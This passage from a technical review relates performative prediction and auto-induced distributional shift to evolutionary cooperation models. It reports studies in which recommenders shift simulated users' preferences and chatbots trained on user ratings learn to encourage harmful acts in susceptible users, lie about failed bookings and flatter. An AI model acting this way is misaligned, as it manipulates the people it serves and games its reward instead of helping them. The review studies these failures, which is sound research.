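In other recent work, Farina and Perdomo drop the assumption that the data respond smoothly. They let the system draw at random from several models, and call a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data that the mixture produced. They prove that, however the data respond, stable mixtures result from common learning algorithms whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, such as gradient descent on convex losses. In the cut-off case, retraining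 on all past data instead of only the latest gives predictions of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, which approach the optimum of one half.

That method may require many deployments, and a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that finds a stable mixture with a number of deployments roughly proportional to d log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the permitted error. Making τ ten times smaller therefore only adds a fixed number of deployments. If εβ/μ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture also gives a single stable model. This newer method assumes a convex loss, and the number of deployments grows with d, so it is practical for a credit score with ten parameters but not for a language model with billions.

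A developer also has only a sample of the data in each round. A sampling error changes the next model, which changes the data that the next sample comes from. In the effort example, a quarter of each error carries over, so the variance of the estimate ends up about 7 per cent higher than the variance from one round's sampling alone. If nine-tenths carried over, it would be more than five times the one-round variance.

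*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates these inherited errors and tests its method on a language model that answers questions in a fast or a slow mode. A small program called a router randomly picks a mode for each of five attempts at a question, using probabilities that training adjusts. The mode used in the best attempt becomes the router's training label. The router therefore influences its own labels, because a mode it rarely picks has few chances to produce the best attempt.

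At the stable point, the router chose the slow mode 53 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent at the start, and 56 per cent on mathematics questions. A 95 per cent confidence region calculated after one round of retraining contained the stable router in only 85 per cent of repeated trials. This rose to 99 per cent when the region was calculated after 55 rounds and allowed for the remaining distance to the stable point. Errors inherited from earlier rounds made almost no difference here because the feedback was weak. In a simulated lending market with much stronger feedback, ignoring inherited errors lowered coverage from 97 to 92 per cent. The language model stayed fixed throughout the routing experiment, so the results do not show how errors build up when such a model retrains on its own text.

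### From one learner to several

Performative prediction has the same kind of feedback as the patch model, and its stateful version has a similar memory. But the basic version has only one learner, so models don't compete and successful ones aren't copied. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) describes a special case of the stateful version in which the mix of groups in the data evolves according to how accurate the model is for each group.

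In the patch model, cooperators can spread because they hold the better patches. Retraining a single learner resembles a patch model with no linkage, because it compares every candidate model on the same data, which came from whichever model the developer deployed. A candidate that would have led to better data does not score higher for it. Retraining therefore stops at 4/3, even though the system has no rival that could take over its users and would keep the whole benefit of moving to 2.

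*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies several learners, each of which can affect everyone's data. For example, the forecasts of different mapping apps together influence the travel times that all of them try to predict. The paper defines two kinds of equilibrium. In a performatively stable equilibrium, every learner's model is the best one for the current data. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner could do better by changing its model, even after accounting for how that change would affect the data.

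In a two-system version of the effort example, both systems serve the same users, and the average response is 1 + 0.125(θ₁ + θ₂). Each system's payoff depends on its own effort as before.

| How the systems choose | Effort of each | Average response | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both retrain on the latest data (stable equilibrium)** | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| **Each counts its own influence (Nash equilibrium)** | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
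| **Both maximise their joint payoff** | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

If both systems put in an effort of 2 and one then cuts its effort to 1.6, it earns 1.04 and the other earns 0.90. If both cut to 1.6, they earn 0.96 each. Choosing between these two levels of effort is therefore a social dilemma. A better response from users is a shared resource, like the fisheries and pastures of the earlier models. If ten systems shared the same total influence, each would choose an effort of only 1.38 even if it accounted for its own effect, which is barely more than the effort that retraining gives.

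Several learners can also make retraining less stable. According to Farina and Perdomo, the conditions that Narang and colleagues use require the learners' squared εβ/μ values to sum to less than 1. If εβ/μ is 0.25 for every learner, this holds for up to 15 learners. Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures extends to any number of learners without this condition, provided each uses a suitable algorithm.

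These versions add competing learners and a shared environment, but the number of learners stays fixed and each one adjusts only its own model. Systems do not become more common when they do better or get replaced when they do worse.

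## Do learning systems exploit the changes they cause?

Some training methods replace unsuccessful learners with copies of successful ones. In a small experiment, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that such copying led learners to exploit changes that their designers meant them to ignore. They introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" in the same paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

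If a crash predictor warns drivers and they brake, later data contain fewer crashes because of the warnings. This shift is auto-induced, unlike the change in inputs when a predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads. Reducing crashes is also the purpose of the system. Other auto-induced shifts let a learner improve its score by changing the task. For example, a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better, but also by changing what they like or driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict.

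### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues describe a learner's incentive to behave in a certain way with three terms:

- The incentive is **present** if the behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is **revealed** if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is **hidden**.
- It is **pursued** if the learner actually behaves that way.

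If some of a recommender's users are easier to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive away the less predictable ones. This incentive may be hidden from a myopic learner, which is trained only for immediate reward, because a user's departure affects only later scores. A training method that takes later scores into account could reveal the incentive, but the recommender might still not pursue it, because it may be too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away.

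It is therefore hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden. A learner that does not change its users today may start to after more training. To avoid this problem, Krueger and colleagues use tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

In the main task, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current action and its previous one.

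| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more immediately, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −1/2. The agents train with a discount factor of zero, which gives no weight to later rewards, so they should learn to defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, even though it earns more. Cooperation stands for any behaviour that gives up immediate reward to create better conditions later.

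Agents that trained without copying almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and repeatedly overwrites the worst with copies of the best. It works as follows:

1. Each learner trains separately for an interval of T steps.
2. The program ranks the learners by their reward on the last step of the interval.
3. It replaces the bottom 20 per cent with copies from the top 20 per cent. The copies have the same parameters, and so the same behaviour, and the same training settings, such as how fast they learn.
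4. It makes small random changes to the training settings and starts the next interval.

Large populations often learned to cooperate under this method, although each learner still trained only on immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found more cooperation in larger populations and with shorter intervals between copying. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the program to copy. Shorter intervals leave less time for individual training to push the learners back towards defection.

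The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. A learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best immediate prediction for both. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, however, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on one number but removes the next step's error on the other. Ordinary training kept the prediction near zero, while population-based training with large populations often pushed it above 0.5.

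### Why copying favours cooperation

When an interval lasts several steps, a learner that cooperated throughout gets a reward of 0 on the last step, and one that defected throughout gets −1/2. The ranking therefore includes a delayed benefit that the learners' own training ignores. But cooperation also appeared when T was 1, meaning the program ranked learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner cooperating now was probably also cooperating on the previous step, so cooperators tend to be in the better state.

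They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one, A, starts to defect. The program replaces one learner after each step, and the copy takes over the environment of the learner it replaces. They explain the first two steps, and the rest follow from the reward table.

| Step | A | B | Other three | Replacement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A's copy replaces B |
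| **2** | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | B's copy replaces A |
| **3** | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator's copy replaces A |
| **4** | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator's copy replaces A |
| **5** | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator's copy replaces B |

A defector gains once from the good state that earlier cooperation produced, then falls to the bottom of the ranking. Krueger and colleagues write that the cycle repeats after step 2. But under their own reward table, both defectors earn −1/2 at step 3 and everyone cooperates after step 5, which supports their main point more strongly than a repeating cycle would.

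In one of two further experiments to separate the possible causes of cooperation, Krueger and colleagues replaced copying between learners with a second learning algorithm that adjusted the agents to maximise their total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was above 1, so maximising reward over more than one step is enough to produce it without copying.

The other experiment used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards and usually chooses the one with the higher estimate. The estimates included only immediate reward, and the agent was not part of a population. If good and bad states were equally common after each action, the agent would average 0 from defecting and −1/2 from cooperating. But an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets 0 when it cooperates and −1/2 when it defects, which can make cooperation look as good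 as defection.

In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Of 30 runs, including these five, 10 ended with the agent mostly cooperating. This result depended on starting the agent in the good state with one artificial memory of defecting and receiving −1/2. Without this set-up, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a single myopic learner can fail the test, but not how often one would fail in practice.

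### Moving learners to new environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step, so that none keeps the copy it altered. Each learner finds its new copy in the state the previous learner left. If there are more learners than steps between rankings, no learner uses the same copy twice in that time. A cooperator then gives up reward to improve an environment that a rival uses.

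Swapping stopped all 30 Q-learning runs from becoming mostly cooperative. It also brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in most settings, but not in small populations with short intervals between rankings. With 10 learners and a ranking after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain why, but chance may play a part. Each ranking replaces two of the ten learners based on one reward, and that reward depends more on the state a learner inherits, which is worth 1, than on its own action, which is worth 1/2.

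This task closely resembles the conservation game, in which cooperators pay to keep their own patches rich. Krueger and colleagues do not make the comparison themselves, but it follows directly from their reward table. An environment is rich if its last occupant cooperated and poor if it defected. A rich environment adds e = 1 to the reward, cooperating costs c = 1/2, and the remaining −1/2 applies to everyone, so it does not affect who does better. As in the patch model, the advantage of cooperating is

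e(p_C − p_D) − c,

where p_C and p_D are the proportions of cooperators and of defectors in the rich state. With a population of steady cooperators and steady defectors in equal numbers, it gives:

| | Cooperators in the rich state | Defectors in the rich state | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learners keep their environments** | All | None | 1 × (1 − 0) − 1/2 = +1/2 |
| **Learners swap environments** | Half | Half | 1 × (1/2 − 1/2) − 1/2 = −1/2 |

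Swapping leaves the costs and benefits unchanged but removes linkage, which falls from 0.25 to zero in this example. Rapid turnover weakened cooperation in the patch model for the same reason.

Partial swapping gives results between these two. If each learner in a large population kept its environment with probability k at every step and otherwise took over a random one, p_C − p_D would equal k. The advantage of cooperating would be k − 1/2, so cooperation would be advantageous only if learners kept their environments more than half the time.

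The patch model resembles population-based training more closely in its payoffs than in how it replaces individuals. In the patch model, offspring land on random patches, whereas population-based training puts copies in the lowest scorers' environments, which are often poor. A copied cooperator can therefore start with a reward of −1, as in step 4 of the example, and the program may overwrite it before it benefits from restoring its environment.

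### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click and chooses one to show at the top. Showing an article always increases that type of user's interest in its topic. It also changes how often such users return, depending on how much they like the article. The recommender therefore changes its users however it is trained, and the experiment tests whether population-based training makes it change them more.

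Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, ranked by accuracy every ten steps. Under population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner than under ordinary training, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and one type typically dominated after a few hundred steps. More accurate recommenders might change users more because of their accuracy alone, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training still produced larger changes above 60 per cent accuracy, but smaller ones below that level.

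These results held across different settings only if the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. In the main experiment, the mix changed at ten times the rate of the interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that when interests change too quickly, a recommender has to keep relearning its predictions and cannot benefit from the shift.

Context swapping failed in this simulation. It made little difference to how much users changed under population-based training, and mainly slowed learning when there was no copying. Krueger and colleagues attribute the failure to each copy of the environment developing its own mix of users, so that a recommender that does well in one copy may do badly in the next. The learners did not return to the same users too soon, since there were 20 learners and only ten steps between rankings.

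Copying may weaken the remedy in another way, which they did not test. In the prisoner's dilemma, any learner can use a good state equally well, but in the news service, a changed audience is most useful to a recommender whose predictions resemble those of the one that changed it. Population-based training fills the population with near-copies, so a recommender's changes may benefit its successor more than they would an unrelated rival.

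### Recommenders trained for later engagement

Later simulations in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic recommender with one trained to maximise engagement over a longer period. The simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also choose more predictably, which lets a recommender engage them more.

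The far-sighted recommender drove users towards one of these predictable sets of preferences. The myopic one did too, but less strongly, so removing the incentive to change users' preferences did not prevent the change.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Myopic** | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| **Far-sighted** | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| **Far-sighted, with a penalty for changing users** | 5.28 | 6.21 |

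The last column scores the items users chose against their initial preferences. By this measure, the far-sighted recommender increased engagement, but users chose items they would hardly have valued at the start. The penalty lowered engagement by about 30 per cent but greatly improved this score. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be worthwhile, and that real settings may differ. People's preferences also change for good reasons, so keeping those preferences fixed would not necessarily serve people better.

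*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) gives a stricter test of whether a recommender exploits its influence. The test compares the recommender with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations cannot change what users want. If the two would ever choose differently, the original exploits its influence. The paper's recommender, which chose between left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles for simulated users, learned to exploit its effect on them, though the simulation again included a rule by which articles changed users.

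The paper also considers rewarding the recommender for the engagement that a fixed model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual engagement. Changing the user would then not increase its reward. But if someone became interested in politics independently, the outdated model would keep discouraging political recommendations. Designers would need to separate changes the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway, which both this paper and Carroll and colleagues treat as an unsolved problem.

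More recent work also often assumes the change in users. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people who always click drift away from their initial opinions, while those who gradually cut back their use return to them. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses language models to simulate users whose preferences evolve as they receive recommendations. Researchers can use such models to compare recommenders or ways for users to respond, but not to establish how much real people change.

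### Language models trained on users' ratings

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users in four kinds of conversation. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbots learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval, to lie about failed bookings, and to agree with extreme political views.

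In the therapy conversations, the researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful advice. Even when only 2 per cent would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice while treating the others appropriately. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this behaviour. Mixing in safety training had little effect, even when it made up 75 per cent of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking.

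Most of these behaviours exploit what users already want or cannot see, so they don't require the chatbot to change anyone. The closest match to auto-induced shift is a set of conversations in which simulated users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues designed the simulation to produce that good experience, and they call the set-up unrealistic.

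Their training optimised only one or two steps ahead. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) used real reactions instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a model to predict when users would give a reply a heart, which happened for about 0.1 per cent of messages. They then trained two chatbots partly on these predictions and randomly assigned users to one of them or to an ordinary version, with at least a million prompts for each.

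| Chatbot | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 0 | – | 0.72% |
| **Moderate** | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| **Aggressive** | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily, and both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful. The chatbots had learned which replies people already reward. The random assignment shows that the training raised the number of hearts, but not that users' preferences changed.

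A larger deployment had a similar problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users). Tests with a small number of users looked good, but OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days of its release.

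OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company relied too much on short-term feedback and plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users later regret. Following Krueger and colleagues' reasoning, it could also reveal an incentive that short-term ratings had hidden, since a chatbot can raise later satisfaction by serving users better or by making them easier to satisfy.

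Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such an incentive in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They examined 1.5 million conversations for the potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential was most common for beliefs, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the potential for any of these distortions was moderate or severe.

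Ratings also stayed above average when users showed signs that they had adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice or judgements, often because those users expressed regret. Raw ratings could therefore reward a chatbot for changing what people believe, as long as those people do not notice the harm. But these data are observational, and the same users might have rated a different reply just as highly.

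Training does not always pass on such a preference. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and selected among them with a standard preference model, a program trained to score replies as people would. Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of replies with the potential to distort. The incentive may therefore be present in users' ratings but largely hidden by how developers turn preferences into reward.

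A chatbot can also change users in ways that might lead them to rely on it more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given the choice, most participants preferred the sycophantic version to more balanced ones, because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood. If training rewarded continued use, this effect on users could raise the reward. The study did not test whether a chatbot would learn to produce the effect.

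### What real platforms show

Companies already train recommenders on users' responses, aiming for results beyond the next click. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase its reward. In live tests, training on user feedback raised time spent in the app by 0.299 per cent and watch time by 0.610 per cent. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has deployed rewards for deeper engagement within a visit and for users taking up new interests, and that these rewards consistently improved engagement and retention in live tests.

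These recommenders are therefore not purely myopic, and Pinterest's is directly rewarded for expanding users' interests. However, engagement also rises when a recommender finds things that people already like. A randomised experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows how difficult it is to distinguish expanding users' interests from finding existing ones.

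A short-video platform wanted people to use it less at night, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent compared with users who did not get the promotion. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. Because those users rarely saw such videos, they produced little evidence of liking them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed those users more related videos. Their evidence for this account is that recommendations changed after the campaign and that the effects differed with how much celebrity content users had seen before.

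The experiment shows a full loop on a real platform, in which changed recommendations led to new behaviour, new training data and further changes in recommendations. But the platform started the loop by promoting the videos, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender discovered existing tastes instead of creating new ones. A platform could test whether a far-sighted recommender changes tastes by randomly assigning users to it or to a myopic one, then showing both groups the same random selection of videos. A lasting difference in what the groups chose would be evidence that the recommender had changed users' tastes, and comparing the two systems' recommendations could then help show whether training had rewarded that change.

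## Can learning replace reproduction and competition in the model?

A learner that cooperates with probability x resembles a population in which a share x of the players cooperate. In both, the mixture shifts towards whichever action does better, but in the learner this happens without births or deaths, as the two actions compete for probability.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, found conditions under which a simple form of trial-and-error learning follows the replicator equation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out the rule. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After an action with payoff u, the learner closes a fraction αu of the gap between that action's probability and 1, where α is the step size. With two actions, there are two possibilities at each step:

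- With probability x the learner cooperates, and x rises by αu_C(1 − x).
- With probability 1 − x it defects, and x falls by αu_D x.

The average change per step is αx(1 − x)(u_C − u_D). If Δ stands for the payoff advantage of cooperating and one unit of time is 1/α steps, this becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ,

which is the replicator equation.

The match holds for very small steps over a fixed period. With larger steps, chance can lead a learner to settle permanently on the worse action, because every payoff under this rule strengthens the action that earned it, even if the other action would have earned more. For example, if cooperating has a payoff of 0.6, defecting has a payoff of 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and learners start at x = 0.5, a rough calculation suggests that about 4 per cent of them end up always defecting. Chance can likewise eliminate the better strategy from a small population.

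### Learning by gradient

Many modern learners adjust their parameters in whichever direction raises expected reward fastest. A learner with two actions typically stores a score for each, s_C and s_D, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

x = exp(s_C) / [exp(s_C) + exp(s_D)].

The effect on x follows in three steps.

1. A small rise in s_C raises x by x(1 − x) times that rise, and a small rise in s_D lowers x by the same proportion.
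2. Expected reward therefore has a slope of x(1 − x)Δ with respect to s_C and −x(1 − x)Δ with respect to s_D. Training moves each score at a speed equal to its slope.
3. The gap between the scores widens at a rate of 2x(1 − x)Δ, and x changes at x(1 − x) times that rate.

The result is

dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²Δ.

The natural policy gradient removes the extra factor by limiting how much each step changes the learner's behaviour, instead of how much it changes the scores. A standard measure of the difference between two policies, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about dx²/[2x(1 − x)] for a small change dx. The learner chooses the dx that maximises

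Δ dx − dx²/[2ηx(1 − x)],

where η sets the size of the step. The best choice is dx = ηx(1 − x)Δ, so the natural gradient gives the replicator equation. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, use this connection to build a learning algorithm for neural networks. It differs from the ordinary method by one line of code.

With two actions, both gradients push x in the same direction and are zero at the same points. They differ in speed, especially when one action is rare. The following are the times cooperation takes to reach 50 per cent if it has an advantage of 1.

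| Starting probability of cooperating | Replicator equation | Ordinary softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| **1%** | 4.6 | 54 |
| **0.1%** | 6.9 | 506 |

This difference matters when the environment changes which action is better. In one cycle that Weitz and colleagues describe, cooperators fall below 5 in a million before conditions favour them again. With a constant advantage of 1, cooperators starting from that level would take about 12 units of time to reach one half under the replicator equation and about 100,000 under the softmax gradient.

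Hennes and colleagues show the problem in a game where the learner wins by matching its opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also has a third action that always loses. In this game, the softmax learner's shortfall, compared with always playing the best single action, grew in proportion to the length of the game. For an algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation in discrete steps, the shortfall stayed constant.

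### Selection among a model's behaviours

With three or more actions, the replicator equation and the softmax gradient can even change an action's probability in opposite directions. Suppose a learner gives one correct answer 60 per cent of the time, another correct answer 10 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.7. The replicator equation makes both correct answers more common. The softmax gradient initially makes the less common correct answer rarer, although its reward is above average, because the score of the more common one rises six times as fast.

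In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find a similar effect in a mathematical model of training language models on problems with checkable answers. The language model writes several answers to a question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. In their equations, the correct approach that starts out most common eventually displaces the other correct ones, whereas under the replicator equation equally successful strategies would keep their relative shares. They recover the replicator equation by limiting how far each training step changes the policy. They also compare the chance effects of sampling only a few answers to genetic drift, the random change in how common genes are in a finite population.

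Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show this kind of selection in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained a small language model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob", with roughly equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse, though the questions under the two labels were identical. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model ended up answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions.

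Training changed which of two existing behaviours the model expressed. The researchers deliberately built this mixture of behaviours, so the result shows that selection can happen inside one model, but not that ordinary training usually works this way.

### Why a myopic learner neglects its patch

In the patch model, the advantage of cooperating is e(p_C − p_D) − c, where p_C and p_D are the proportions of cooperators and defectors on rich patches. Now put a single learner on a single patch. The patch is already rich or poor when the learner acts. If the learner chooses at random according to its current policy, both of its actions meet a rich patch equally often. Then p_C = p_D, linkage is zero, and a myopic learner sees only the cost:

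dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

This is the same decline as in the donation game. Cooperating enriches the patch, but whichever action the learner takes next gets the benefit. Two actions of one learner cannot be separated the way a cooperator and a defector can in evolution, where they can occupy different patches at the same time and each bears the consequences of its own strategy.

Linkage can reappear when an agent learns from a record of its past actions. Krueger and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on immediate reward, and some kept cooperating because their past actions were correlated with the state of the environment. Suppose such an agent cooperates in 95 per cent of steps for half its time and in 5 per cent for the other half. Over the whole record, it was in the rich state for about 90 per cent of its cooperative actions but only 10 per cent of its defections. With e = 1 and c = 1/2,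 cooperating appears better by about 0.3, although it always lowers the immediate reward by 0.5. A learner that compared its actions within the same state would not make this mistake.

### Looking ahead in place of low turnover

A learner can also benefit from its own investment if it values later rewards. In the self-play dilemma of Krueger and colleagues, cooperating lowers the current reward by c and raises the next one by e. With a discount factor of γ, the advantage of cooperating is

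Δ = γe − c.

The discount factor γ plays the role that p_C − p_D plays in the patch model. Since e = 1 and c = 1/2, cooperation is the better choice if γ is above 1/2.

Context swapping still weakens this incentive. If the learner keeps its environment with probability k at each step and otherwise moves to an unrelated one, the advantage becomes γke − c. A learner with γ = 0.9 that keeps its environment half the time should defect, because γk = 0.45 is less than c/e = 0.5.

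The conservation game allows a closer comparison. A rare cooperator among defectors can spread if eλ/(λ + σ) > c, where λ is the speed at which it restores its patch and σ is the rate at which it loses the patch. Suppose a learner faces the same situation and also discounts the future at a rate r, so that a reward one unit of time later has a weight of γ = exp(−r). After a time t, the learner still holds its patch with probability exp(−σt), and a reward at that point has a weight of exp(−rt). The two multiply to exp(−(σ + r)t), so turnover and discounting simply add:

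eλ/(λ + σ + r) > c.

With e = 3, c = 1 and λ = 1, the condition gives these results.

| Player | Turnover σ | Discount rate r | Average gain from tending the patch (cost: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare cooperator in the patch model** | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Learner that always keeps its patch** | 0 | 1 (γ = 0.37) | 1.5 |
| **Learner that may lose its patch** | 1 | 1 (γ = 0.37) | 1.0 |
| **Myopic learner** | Any | Infinite (γ = 0) | 0 |

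A high discount factor has the same effect on this decision as low turnover. A patient learner that expects to lose its patch soon may have no more reason to look after it than an impatient one that will keep it.

### Where the parallel breaks down

Turnover in the patch model rises with the population's success, which is why Hauert and colleagues' example with e = 3, c = 1 and λ = 1 settles with half the population cooperating. A designer usually fixes the discount factor, so a learner with a permanent patch and r = 1 has no such limit on cooperation. It should always tend its patch if λ is above 0.5 and never if it is below.

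Turnover and discounting also differ in who benefits from an improved patch. When a cooperator loses its patch, a rival may take it over and benefit from the improvements. A learner that discounts the future still receives the later reward itself, even though it gives that reward little weight now, so discounting creates no free riders.

A learner may also respond to the state of its patch, whereas the players in the conservation game follow fixed strategies. When defectors degraded patches slowly in that game (λ = 2 and ρ = 0.1), only about 39 per cent of patches were rich. A far-sighted learner with a permanent patch could restore it and then neglect it until it turned poor again. The learner would spend about 9 per cent of its time restoring the patch, which would be rich for the other 91 per cent. Evolution could produce the same habit if the model included it as a strategy, so the advantage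 comes from responding to the patch's state and not from learning itself.

How a learner finds a good policy also matters. Suppose restoring a patch takes three consecutive steps, each costing 0.5, after which the patch pays 1 per step indefinitely. The investment is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above about 0.69. A learner with an accurate model of the world could calculate this and start work immediately. Gradual selection could not build up the habit one step at a time, because a player that completed only one or two steps would pay the cost and get nothing.

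Learning by trial and error has much the same problem as gradual selection. A learner that works in only 1 per cent of steps has a one-in-a-million chance of working three steps in a row on any attempt, so it rarely experiences the benefit. A high discount factor makes later rewards count, but it does not help the learner discover how to get them. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, training cannot create a behaviour that starts with a probability of zero.

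Conversely, an investment can spread even when no learner optimizes for future rewards. In Krueger and colleagues' population-based training, ranking and copying learners gave future rewards weight, as a nonzero discount factor would.

Large populations cooperated more, perhaps partly because gradient learning is slow when an agent almost always cooperates or almost always defects. Each agent in the self-play dilemma had one parameter, which set its probability of defecting, so on average its own training changed x at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x)². The starting parameters were drawn from a bell curve. The most cooperative agent would typically start at about 96 per cent cooperation in a population of 1,000, compared with 82 per cent in a population of ten. At a learning rate of 0.1, training alone would take about 640 steps to bring the first agent down to 50 per cent and about 150 to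 do the same to the second. The program therefore has more time to copy an unusually cooperative agent in a large population.

Copying of this kind adds a second level of change. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns against confusing the two levels, and distinguishes equations for one learner's policy from those for a population whose members each learn. At the population level, *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives an equation very similar to the replicator equation, in which each policy's fitness follows from the learning process instead of being assumed.

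### Learners that share a resource

Foresight protects a patch that belongs to one learner, but it may not protect a shared resource. Suppose five learners fish a lake whose stock doubles each season, up to a limit of 100. If they leave 50 fish, the stock returns to 100, so each can take 10 fish every season. Now suppose one of them takes 20 instead. That leaves 40 fish, which double to only 80, and the group has to take 20 fewer fish next season to let the stock recover. If the five share that reduction equally, each catches 4 fewer.

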